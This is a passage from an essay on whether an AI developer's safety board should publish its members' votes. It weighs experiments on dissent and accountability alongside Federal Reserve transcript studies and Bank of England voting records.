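Dissent seemed to help even when the dissenter was wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They therefore said more about the best candidate, even when nobody had initially favoured that candidate. One group in full agreement compared preferences and decided without mentioning any facts. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

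The benefit of a wrong dissenter is less certain than that of a right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a benefit that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). Stasser and Titus had found none, with conflicting groups succeeding 12% of the time and agreeing groups 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had a better method, because they formed groups from the preferences students wrote down, but this meant they could not assign students entirely at random. Students who spotted the best pilot from a misleading sheet may also have been more persuasive.

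Even so, three quarters of the groups with only wrong dissenters failed, while every group with all the facts succeeded. A board should therefore give every member the complete test results, if it can, before it tries to encourage disagreement. When members have knowledge that colleagues cannot easily absorb, disagreement gives them a reason to explain it.

All of this benefit came from disagreement within the group. The students had agreed to be filmed for research, but the public would not see their votes. A board could copy the useful part of the procedure by having members write down their preferences privately before discussion, without publishing anything. Publication would add to the benefit only if it made members more willing to voice doubts. It might make them less willing, since some of the best-informed students in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment misled a partner when outsiders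 could see individual votes.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A board whose members all agree could ask one of them to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, describes a test of this idea in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant exchanged arguments about how much compensation to award in a case with other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written beforehand. Two of these fictional colleagues shared the participant's preference for a low award, and a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

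*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. It also varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion and, if they did, whether that opinion matched the assigned role. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

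These experiments measured how individuals think, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that reading a contrary opinion may differ from debating it in a group. They also cite reviews that found devil's advocates improve group decisions. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than none, and a sincere critic is probably better than an assigned one.

The difference between sincere and assigned dissent matters even more when dissents are published. Outsiders can learn from a sincere dissent that one member judged the evidence differently. An assigned dissent gives them no information about how close the decision was, so a board that published both kinds would have to label them.

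### When an audience improves thinking

Psychologists have extensively studied *accountability*, the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research and concludes that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, depending on the audience and the timing. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. They then try to anticipate objections from any direction. If they know what the audience wants, it is easiest to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they put their effort into defending it.

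These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock, one of the review's two authors, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and added that people must also respect the audience.

An employee on a safety board usually knows what the chief executive would like to hear, so accountability to management alone does not meet the requirement that members be unsure of their audience's views. Outside readers with varied opinions might come closer to meeting it, provided that the board settled the disclosure rule before members saw the model's test results. Publishing signed opinions has a drawback that publishing only vote counts does not, because a member who has signed an opinion on one model has a position to defend when the board reviews the next.

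The effect of accountability also depends on what the audience judges. Under *process accountability*, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer for how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability in their review, because people who expect to be judged only on the result have less incentive to examine their own reasoning. In Prat's model, by contrast, it is better to show results and hide actions, but the model concerns experts who want to look able and leaves out the effort they put into thinking.

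*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies of process accountability. It consistently improved judgment in fairly simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Many threshold determinations seem complex in this way. For example, a high score on a biology test may mean little unless the model can also guide a novice through the practical steps.

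For many release decisions, process is all that outsiders can judge, and for that they would need separate opinions as well as a count.

### From students to senior staff

The students in Zurich and Bologna competed for small sums. The largest bonus for steering a Bologna group to the wrong colour was 14 cents a round, while a senior employee at an AI developer may have a career and a lot of equity at stake. Larger stakes could make people more anxious to please, which would strengthen the conformity effect. But experienced staff might be harder to intimidate, and their colleagues already have a fair idea of how able they are. The experiments show that publicity can change votes and conversations, but they are a poor guide to how much it would change them on a real board.

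Both voting experiments also regrouped students between rounds, so they could not easily build trust or punish one another for awkward votes, whereas board members may work together for years. The students also learned the right colour within minutes. This quick feedback rewarded accuracy in a way that work on a safety board may not.

In an experiment published in 1999 as *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The paper reports that accountability had considerably different effects on them than on students in laboratory experiments. Accountable managers sometimes stressed information that was acceptable to the group they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. On a safety board, the team that built the model and the team that tested it could each be such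 a group, and both would probably know how their member had voted before the public did.

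## The Federal Reserve's transcripts and recorded dissents

Most of the evidence on how senior professionals react to publicity comes from central banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, publishes its policymakers' votes and, years later, almost everything they said before voting. Researchers can therefore see how much disagreement the votes leave out, and compare meetings before and after 1993, when the policymakers learned that outsiders would one day read their discussions.

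The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates at about eight meetings a year. When full, it has 19 members: seven governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each regional bank's board picks its president for a renewable five-year term, but the governors must approve the choice. All 19 members join the discussion, but only twelve vote: the governors, the New York president and four of the other eleven presidents, in rotation.

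The committee announces its decision on the day of the vote, in a statement that names the members on each side and includes a line on what the dissenters wanted. In October 2026, for example, it voted 10 to 2 to keep its main rate at 3.75% to 4%. The two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, "preferred to raise the target range" by a quarter of a percentage point, according to the statement as quoted in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Minutes follow about three weeks later and summarise the arguments, mostly without names. A nearly verbatim transcript with names comes out after about five years.

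### How the transcripts became public

Fed staff began taping the meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff later erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after typing up the discussions, and they kept the typescripts in an archive.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the Fed's archive of transcripts became public. In 1993 Congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, was pressing it to be more open. Most members of the committee learned of the archive on a conference call on 15 October. Alan Greenspan, the chair, was evasive with Congress at first and opposed releasing anything verbatim. He had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". As the pressure grew, the Fed soon agreed to publish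 the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had good reason to expect this from November 1993.

Economists call this a natural experiment because the change came from outside and surprised nearly everyone it affected. Nobody introduced it to fix a problem with the discussions, and the same people sat on the committee before and after. Hansen and colleagues found similar or larger effects when they excluded the four members who had heard about the transcripts earlier.

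The five-year delay makes the test more useful. A transcript that old can hardly move financial markets, so members who changed their behaviour were probably thinking of their reputations. However, the Fed was already publishing votes by name before 1993, so the episode shows the effect of adding delayed transcripts to named votes, but not the effect of publishing votes that had been secret.

### Changes in the discussion after 1993

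*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first paper to use the episode in this way. It compares what members said about Greenspan's proposals before and after the discovery, using 72 meetings he chaired between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew the public would read their words, which Meade and Stasavage interpret as a conformity effect. A 2004 version of the paper found the effect in opinions on both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's hint about the likely direction of its next move.

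A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the transcripts from that of other changes around 1993. The economy was recovering from a recession, which may have left members with less to disagree about. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, including Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen. The economist John Taylor published an influential formula for setting interest rates, which may have made discussions narrower and more technical at every central bank. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing its rate changes on the day it made them. Greenspan may also have become more dominant.

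Hansen and colleagues tried to get around this problem by comparing how much newcomers and veterans changed. Outsiders already have a settled opinion of veterans, so if career concerns were behind the changes, newcomers should have reacted more strongly. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. They measured experience as years spent working anywhere in the Fed, and followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 over the four years before and the four years after.

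Hansen and colleagues could not read and score every speech by hand, so they used a *topic model*, a program that sorts text by theme. The program finds the themes without being given a list, by grouping words that tend to appear in the same statements. This produced 40 topics, each a list of words with weights, including one about inflation and another about trade. A word such as "growth" can belong to several topics, since people use it for wages as well as the whole economy. The program then describes each speech as a mixture of topics, such as 30% inflation and 10% trade. To find the topics that mattered for policy, they picked those that best predicted disagreement in an earlier, hand-coded set of transcripts.

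Hansen and colleagues also split each meeting into two discussions. In the first, members presented views on the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. The researchers expected discipline to show up mainly in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

Across all members, the second discussion became more scripted. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Editing may account for part of this change, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and could have removed short interruptions. Comparing members by experience avoids this problem if the editors treated everyone alike. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

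| | First discussion (the economy) | Second discussion (the interest rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
| Similarity of topics to the committee's average | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the first discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not. In the second, they spoke less often, stayed closer to their colleagues' topics, and sounded slightly less like people who disagreed with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication had both a discipline effect and a conformity effect.

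To check these results, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the discovery had come in October 1990, when nothing similar happened. Almost none of the effects in this test were statistically significant. But the estimate for numbers quoted in the first discussion was 47.5%, about the same as the estimate for the real date, though too imprecise to be significant. Newcomers may therefore have been starting to quote more figures anyway, and quoting figures is an easy way to look prepared. The wider range of topics is better evidence of discipline, because in the October 1990 test newcomers' topics moved slightly closer to the average.

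The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreement is also weaker than the 3.5% in the table suggests. That figure comes from a computer's estimate of how much a speech resembles those of known dissenters. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded record of who had actually disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Averaged over all members, the computer's estimate barely changed after 1993, whereas Meade and Stasavage had found a fall in voiced disagreement. Both papers find that publication made some members more guarded, but their results differ on whether open disagreement fell across the committee. The sharp drop in newcomers' questions may be the clearest sign of caution in either paper.

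### Whether publication improved the decisions

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence. They counted members as influential if their colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up their topics, an approach borrowed from rankings of academic papers and web pages. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee rose relative to veterans'. Their influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7%, depending on the measure of similarity, and their influence on the next meeting rose by 1% to 6%. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues infer that newcomers had more to contribute than before, even though they were holding some of it back, and that the discipline effect was therefore at least as strong as the conformity effect.

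The rise from one meeting to the next is hard to interpret because conformity could also raise this score. A newcomer who only repeats the committee's usual topics will seem to predict its topics next time. The rise within a meeting is more convincing because it comes from comparing the first discussion, where newcomers had moved away from their colleagues, with what everyone said in the second. But it is small, and it concerns only which subjects members talked about. Hansen and colleagues say their results do not show that monetary policy improved.

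They recommend that central banks publish the part of a meeting in which members present prepared arguments and keep the free discussion private, much as the Bank of England does. A safety board could similarly publish members' written opinions and keep the debate that came before them private.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, address the quality of decisions more directly. They collected 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and sorted them into calls for a higher or a lower rate. They fitted a model in which each member has a bias towards high or low rates, some level of skill, and some concern about looking like an unbiased expert. They used it to estimate how often members would have been right under secrecy throughout the period, and how often under publication throughout.

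Publication would have improved members' recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, but it was better overall. As in the Zurich experiment, openness changed which mistakes people made. The overall result assumes that the public minds both mistakes equally, and a public that feared inflation much more than unemployment might have preferred secrecy. In the model, publication helps mainly because members play down their biases to look like experts. Members of a safety board might likewise play down a bias for or against releasing AI models if their votes were public.

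The correct interest rate for each meeting is unknown, so the model estimates it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. The model assumes that members' judgments are independent given the state of the economy, so copying or a shared mistake could make members look more accurate than they were.

Iaryczower and colleagues also found that publication reduced disagreement more among governors than among regional presidents. Before 1993, governors disagreed with the chair's proposal 29% of the time. Publication lowered that rate by about 10 percentage points, but lowered the presidents' rate by only about 4. By this estimate, the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president does. Hansen and colleagues had suggested the opposite, because their results became stronger when they left the governors out. Both findings could be right, since Iaryczower's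 team compared governors with presidents, while Hansen's compared newcomers with veterans.

Once their words were going to be public, presidents also began to pay more attention to audiences at home, and those from regions with high unemployment became more likely to support low rates for the whole country. The typical president's recommendation was 0.14 percentage points above the committee's rate in regions with the lowest unemployment relative to the national average, and 0.14 below it in regions with the highest. In the model, larger differences between regions led to more policy errors only when deliberations were published.

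### Disagreement that never reached the vote

The transcripts make it possible to measure hidden dissent. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, recorded whether each speaker at meetings from 1989 to 1997 agreed with Greenspan's proposal. Meade first reported that about 30% of speakers had disagreed about the interest rate, and other writers have often repeated that figure. It was wrong. After two other economists pointed out a problem, Meade published a correction:

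| Meetings from 1989 to 1997 | Share disagreeing |
|---|---|
| Voting members, speaking about the interest rate | 11.8% |
| Non-voting members, speaking about the interest rate | 19.3% |
| Voting members, speaking about the bias | 19.1% |
| Official votes against the decision | 7.5% |

Voting members spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed about 86 times but cast only about 55 dissenting votes. The gap for the rate alone is larger, because the official vote also covered the "bias", the committee's stated leaning on future rate changes. For the longer period from 1970 to 2008, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate voiced disagreement at 22% and official dissent at 7%. By that measure, outsiders who counted votes would have missed roughly two thirds of the disagreement.

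Hidden dissent is often mild. In April 2012, Governor Sarah Raskin voted to leave policy unchanged but told colleagues she felt vaguely uneasy about doing nothing. Meade suggests that members may vote against a proposal only when it is far enough from what they want. They may also fear that many dissents would weaken the Fed, or feel they owe support to the chair, who has to defend the decision before Congress. Some may speak up to influence the next meeting rather than the current one. Meyer (1998), then a Fed governor, gave a similar account. Members often differed but still voted unanimously, particularly when they disagreed about timing rather than principle. One or two dissents were not unusual, but more than two were rare.

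Non-voting members disagreed more often than voting members, perhaps because they did not have to cast a vote that matched their words. The comparison is imperfect, though, because non-voters are always regional presidents, while most voters are governors, who tend to disagree less.

The voting procedure also affects how many dissents are recorded. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?*, a study of the Greenspan years, found that a member's decision to dissent depended partly on the member's place in the alphabetical voting order and on how many colleagues had already dissented. If two members had already dissented, a third might hold back. A safety board that wanted its published count to reflect what members think could have them vote simultaneously in writing.

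Formal dissents have been more common in some periods than in others. According to *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014), they were rare in the committee's first 20 years, from 1936, and became more common in the late 1950s. They rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. Thornton and Wheelock found no correlation with either at other times, so the number of dissents doesn't simply depend on how difficult the decisions are.

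Calomiris (2020) draws on Thornton and Wheelock's counts to show how the governors stopped dissenting. Splitting those counts at the end of 1993 gives the following totals:

| Dissenting votes | 1957 to 1993 | 1994 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional presidents | 169 (4.6 a year) | 72 (3.6 a year) |
| Governors | 204 (5.5 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |

The break coincides with the discovery of the transcripts, but the transcripts cannot easily explain it alone, since governors' votes were already public. Calomiris argues that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors had more opportunity to do so than regional presidents. Meyer later recalled that Greenspan visited the governors one at a time in the week before each meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Federal rules discourage private meetings of the whole committee but do not prevent these individual conversations.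 A safety board whose members work in the same building as the chief executive would have just as many chances to talk beforehand.

The chair's power gives members another reason to save their dissents. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) uses historical transcripts to study how the committee reaches its decisions. According to a University of Texas summary, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), a change in the chair's preferred policy shifts the final decision by almost the same amount, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Gorodnichenko, one of the paper's four authors, writes that members disagree mostly about how monetary policy affects the economy, and much less about the data. More discussion of the same data would not remove that disagreement. Safety board members could similarly accept the same test results but disagree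 about how an attacker would use the model.

Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, believes the lack of dissent did harm. Lacker (2024) argues that the scarcity of dissenting votes when inflation surged after the pandemic, together with the similarity of members' public statements, is strong evidence that their views had become less diverse. The votes alone would be weak evidence, since many members may have had doubts without dissenting, but their speeches strengthen the argument. The transcripts, which are released about five years after each meeting, will show what members said in private.

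### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025 the committee has divided openly and often, during President Trump's campaign for lower interest rates. In July 2025, two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut when the majority wanted no change. In October, according to Gioino, Governor Stephen Miran wanted a bigger cut than the committee made, while Jeff Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, wanted no cut. De Chazal's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* reports three dissents in December. Miran again wanted a larger cut, and Schmid and Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed wanted none. Some weeks earlier, Waller had said at a dinner that people should expect the least groupthink on the committee in a long time.

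Four officials dissented in April 2026. Miran wanted a rate cut. The other three, all regional Fed presidents, objected to wording in the statement that signalled future cuts. A reader who saw only the number of dissents could have wrongly concluded that a large minority wanted lower rates.

In October 2026, governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Hammack became the first governor and regional president to dissent on the same side since 1992. Hammack had explained her views at a conference two weeks earlier, and an economist who heard her told Gioino that Cook's vote was more surprising. Cook had not dissented since joining the board in 2022. Trump has been trying to fire her (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

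Under Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, the Fed still names dissenters on the day of the vote and publishes minutes, such as *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Warsh's new schedule has fewer votes on interest rates in 2027 and 2028, according to *Why two Fed dissents for a hike matter to you* (Owen, 2026), an article on an investors' website. Members would then have fewer chances to record a disagreement, even though the disclosure rules stayed the same.

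### Dissent and promotion

The US president chooses the Fed's chair, so a governor who wants the job has a reason to vote the way the president would like. When Waller dissented in July 2025, news reports were naming him as a possible next chair. Miran had joined the board while on leave from a post as a senior economic adviser to Trump. Either man may have voted as he thought best. Waller had argued publicly that the job market was weakening, and poor employment figures two days after the July vote supported him. But outsiders cannot tell whether a governor is voting out of ambition or conviction when both would lead to the same vote.

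They can still adjust for it. Suppose a governor is right 70% of the time about whether a cut is needed, but has an even chance of voting for one whatever the evidence, to please the president. The governor then votes for a cut 85% of the time when one is needed and 65% of the time when one is not. A vote for a cut therefore raises the chance that a cut is right from 50% to only 57%, compared with 70% if the governor were certainly sincere. Only a sincere governor would vote against a cut, so that vote still raises the chance that a cut is wrong from 50% to 70%.

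By this reasoning, Cook's vote for a higher rate was probably not meant to please Trump, though she might have wanted to please others, such as people who wanted the Fed to show its independence. If an employee on a safety board hopes for promotion, outsiders learn little from their dissent in favour of a launch that the chief executive wants, but would learn much more from their dissent against it.

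Dissent can also be risky for the member, which makes it more believable. Metals Mine's *Why Fed Officials Rarely Vote Against the Chair* summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research study, which found that members who dissent are less likely to influence later policy. The dissent may not be the cause, since a member whose views are far from the chair's would have little influence anyway. Regional presidents have a more direct reason for caution, because the governors must approve their appointments. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, as saying that a young president with a career ahead and a family to support tends to oppose the governors more gently.

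Readers can allow for motives like these only if they know who dissented and in which direction. With an unattributed count, they would have to weigh the vote of a candidate for promotion the same as that of a member with nothing to gain.

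## Published votes at the Bank of England and other central banks

The Bank of England publishes its rate-setters' votes by name, as the Fed does, but they have historically dissented far more often than the Fed's. Its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the UK's main interest rate, at eight scheduled meetings a year. The committee has nine members, each with one vote. Five are internal members: the governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. The other four are external members from universities, business and finance. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, appoints them for three-year terms and can reappoint them once.

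When Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, it required the published minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) to record the voting preferences of the members who took part (Bank of England Act 1998, *Monetary Policy Committee of the Bank*). Members also explain their votes in speeches and before a committee of MPs. In *Independence and responsibility*, a speech published by the Bank, an external member said that members "should not limit themselves to expressing a single MPC view".

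*Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) reports that about half of the committee's meetings up to late 2014 had at least one dissenting vote. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, wrote the review at the Bank's request. The Bank's governor had been outvoted nine times since 1997, whereas neither Alan Greenspan nor Ben Bernanke ever voted in the minority as Fed chair.

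Both central banks published voters' names throughout that period, so publishing names cannot explain the difference. Warsh points to the Fed's tradition of reserving dissent for serious disagreements, and to the MPC's principle that each member answers for their own vote. MPC meetings were also smaller, with about 15 people attending, while the Fed's 19 policymakers met in front of about 60 staff.

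### Whether split votes predict the next decision

If dissenters notice something that the majority has missed, a split vote should help outsiders predict what the committee will do next. Gerlach-Kristen (2004) tested this in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, using a measure called the skew:

skew = average rate that members voted for − rate that the committee set

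If six members vote to hold the rate at 3.75% and three vote for 4%, the average vote is 3.83%, which is 0.08 percentage points above the rate chosen. Gerlach-Kristen found that this gap, called the skew, helped to predict the next changes in Bank Rate, even after allowing for what financial markets expected. Rises were more likely after a minority had voted for a higher rate, and cuts were more likely after a minority had voted for a lower one.

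Recent votes show how the measure works and how it can fail. The table draws on the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) and June and July 2026 announcements, and on the vote counts in *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes*. April's dissenter is assumed to have wanted a quarter-point rise.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | The minority wanted | Skew |
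|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hold at 4% | 5–4 | A cut | −0.11 |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | 5–4 | No change | +0.11 |
| February 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 5–4 | A cut | −0.11 |
| March 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 9–0 | | 0 |
| April 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 8–1 | A rise | +0.03 |
| June 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 7–2 | A rise | +0.06 |
| July 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 6–3 | A rise | +0.08 |

A minority of the committee voted for a cut in November 2025, and the committee cut the rate in December. A minority voted for another cut in February, but conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and by March nobody was voting for one. The minority in favour of a rise then grew from one to three, and in November 2026 the committee raised the rate to 4% by 8 votes to 1. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the previous vote was 6 to 3 against a rise.

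A dissent that predicts the next decision may still have been wrong. Central banks usually change rates in small steps in the same direction, so when a member only wants to move faster, colleagues will often follow. The majority may have been right to wait for more data. On a safety board, a 5–4 vote against release would probably suggest that release was near, but it would not show that the four were right.

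MPC members cast 18 of the 63 votes in the table, or 29%, against the decision, compared with 7.5% at the Fed from 1989 to 1997. The table covers unusually difficult months, though, and the Fed has also been more divided recently.

### Insiders and outsiders

The MPC includes both officials and outsiders, like a safety board on which employees sit with independent trustees. Because the Bank publishes how each member voted, economists can study whether the two groups vote differently and why.

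Some of this work estimates how members' votes respond to the Bank's own forecasts. *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making* (Besley, Meads and Surico, 2007) used the Bank's published forecasts of inflation and its unpublished forecasts of the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. The method allowed for differences in how members responded to the forecasts without assuming there were any. This matters because a simple comparison of group averages could make one or two unusual outsiders look like a general pattern.

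*The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports that outsiders responded differently to the forecasts than insiders did. It also repeats an established finding that insiders chose higher rates, voted as a bloc more often and were more often on the winning side, and it concludes that the committee's structure favours them. Insiders hold five of the nine votes, so they can win every decision if they vote together. A safety board with an employee majority would have the same structure, and if its employees voted as a bloc, a 5 to 4 result could mean that every outsider had objected.

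Members can vote differently because they want different things or because they read the evidence differently. *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco, 2014) used the MPC's votes to separate the two. In its model, each member has a policy preference and forms a private, imperfect assessment of the economy. These assessments strongly influenced votes, even after allowing for preferences. Internal members' assessments were more precise. Internal members also preferred higher rates, but this difference was very small if members took account of what their colleagues' votes implied. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how members judged the economy.

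Less precise assessments can still add new information. *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* compares members' votes with what market economists expected, because a member with private information should depart from the conventional view more often. It finds that external members had information internal members lacked. It also finds that external members may have exaggerated their expertise to win reappointment, based on a change that worked like a natural experiment. This fits Gersbach and Hahn's model of members who want reappointment. External members may therefore dissent in some cases to appear useful.

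New members may also hide their views at first. Hansen and McMahon (*In Brief*) looked for this in the MPC's first ten years of votes and found that external members initially voted much like insiders, then began to favour substantially lower rates after about a year. Their later paper, *First Impressions Matter* (2016), explains the pattern as signalling, in which new members vote for higher rates to show that they are tough on inflation, then relax. In their model, this signalling improves policy overall, and they conclude that committees should publish individual votes and replace members regularly.

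That result supports Sibert's argument for publishing votes, which likewise depends on members wanting to look tough on inflation. The result also means outsiders should be slow to judge a newcomer's views from a few early votes.

None of these votes is fully independent either. Firrell and Reinold (2021), in a study for the Bank's staff blog, built a measure of each member's own view of the economy and found that both this view and colleagues' views mattered for votes. In their model, members give more weight to whichever they think is more informative.

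### The Warsh review

In March 2014 the Bank told MPs that it recorded MPC meetings to help staff write the minutes and then deleted the recordings. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank did not publish transcripts as the Fed does, according to the LSE's *Warsh review why too much transparency is a bad thing*. The Bank asked Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to advise.

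Warsh listened to recordings of meetings and interviewed every current member and everyone who had served since 2007. On the first day of each two-day meeting, members tested competing explanations of the data, questioned each other and seemed willing to change their minds. On the second, they took turns explaining how they would vote, sometimes selecting data to support their case. Warsh called the first day inquiry and the second advocacy, terms borrowed from management research.

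The review recommended different rules for each:

| | First day: free discussion | Second day: the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Stop recording altogether | Keep a full transcript |
| Publication | Minutes that give more of the arguments, without a transcript | Transcript after five to ten years |
| Reason | Members need to test ideas they may later drop | Members have mostly made up their minds and should answer for their positions |

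Warsh also advised the Bank to publish members' names and votes with the decision, instead of two weeks later with the minutes, as it did then. Members who spoke in public during those two weeks had to obscure what they thought, and many then gave speeches in the short period before the next meeting. Prompt publication would let them explain themselves. The review also recommended holding eight meetings a year instead of twelve, to give members and staff more time to think, and publishing the main staff briefings after a delay.

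The Bank of England (2014) accepted the recommendations and chose to publish sooner than they proposed. From August 2015 it published the minutes, as well as the votes, with the decision. It chose to release transcripts of the second day of each meeting after eight years, starting with the March 2015 meeting, and planned to release the staff briefings with them. External members cannot serve that long, so all those who spoke at a meeting should have left the committee by the time its transcript appears.

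The division between the two days is sensible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The members Warsh heard did not expect the recordings to be published, so he could not learn from them how publication would change the second day. Members might settle more beforehand, as Swank and colleagues' model predicts, but researchers will not be able to check because the Bank no longer records the first day. A safety board that followed this advice would protect frank discussion but leave investigators with less evidence after an accident.

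Warsh advised against extending the reforms to the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority. The authority supervises individual banks using confidential information about them, and in 2014 its board made decisions by consensus. Warsh suggested waiting three to five years before reconsidering the reforms for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which guards against unlikely but severe financial crises. He noted that if the committee's members do their jobs well, most of their worst fears will never come true.

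An AI safety board has more in common with those two bodies than with the MPC. It judges particular products, uses confidential test results and tries to prevent rare disasters. The MPC makes repeated, comparable decisions on interest rates, which the public can judge with the help of monthly inflation figures. These differences don't rule out publishing a safety board's votes, which would reveal much less than a transcript, but they make the MPC's success with openness weaker evidence for doing so.

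### The vote that needed two rounds

In August 2025 the MPC had to vote twice to reach a decision. Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025) reports that this had never happened before. The governor, Andrew Bailey, proposed cutting Bank Rate from 4.25% to 4%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) records that in the first vote four members supported the proposal, four preferred no change, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted a larger cut to 3.75%.

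The proposal to cut the rate to 4% failed by 4 votes to 5, even though it was the middle option. Keeping the rate at 4.25% also had only four supporters. Bailey then asked members to choose between the two. Taylor voted for 4%, and the cut passed by 5 votes to 4.

The governor has a casting vote in a tie, but investingLive reports that Bailey said at the press conference that this vote was meant for occasions when an even number of members vote. He thought a second round was appropriate because most members clearly wanted some kind of cut.

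A safety board could easily face the same problem. Suppose four members want to release a model now, four want to wait a month for better safeguards, and one wants to wait six months. The board needs a rule for choosing the final question before anyone votes, because the chair's choice could decide the result. It should also publish both rounds of voting. The Bank of England's minutes showed that one of the five members who voted for the cut thought it too small, which the final count of 5 to 4 did not show.

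The minutes also show that senior officials at the Bank will openly oppose the governor and do not always vote as a bloc, whatever they did in earlier years. Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor for monetary policy, and Huw Pill, the chief economist, both voted against the cut. In November 2025 the other two deputy governors, Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden, voted against the hold that Bailey preferred.

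### Signed reasons

Until late 2025 the Bank of England's minutes named the voters but summarised their reasons by group. In November 2025 the Bank began including a signed paragraph from each of the nine members. The governor presented the change as part of the Bank's response to a review by Bernanke, who is now an Anthropic trustee (Bailey 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*).

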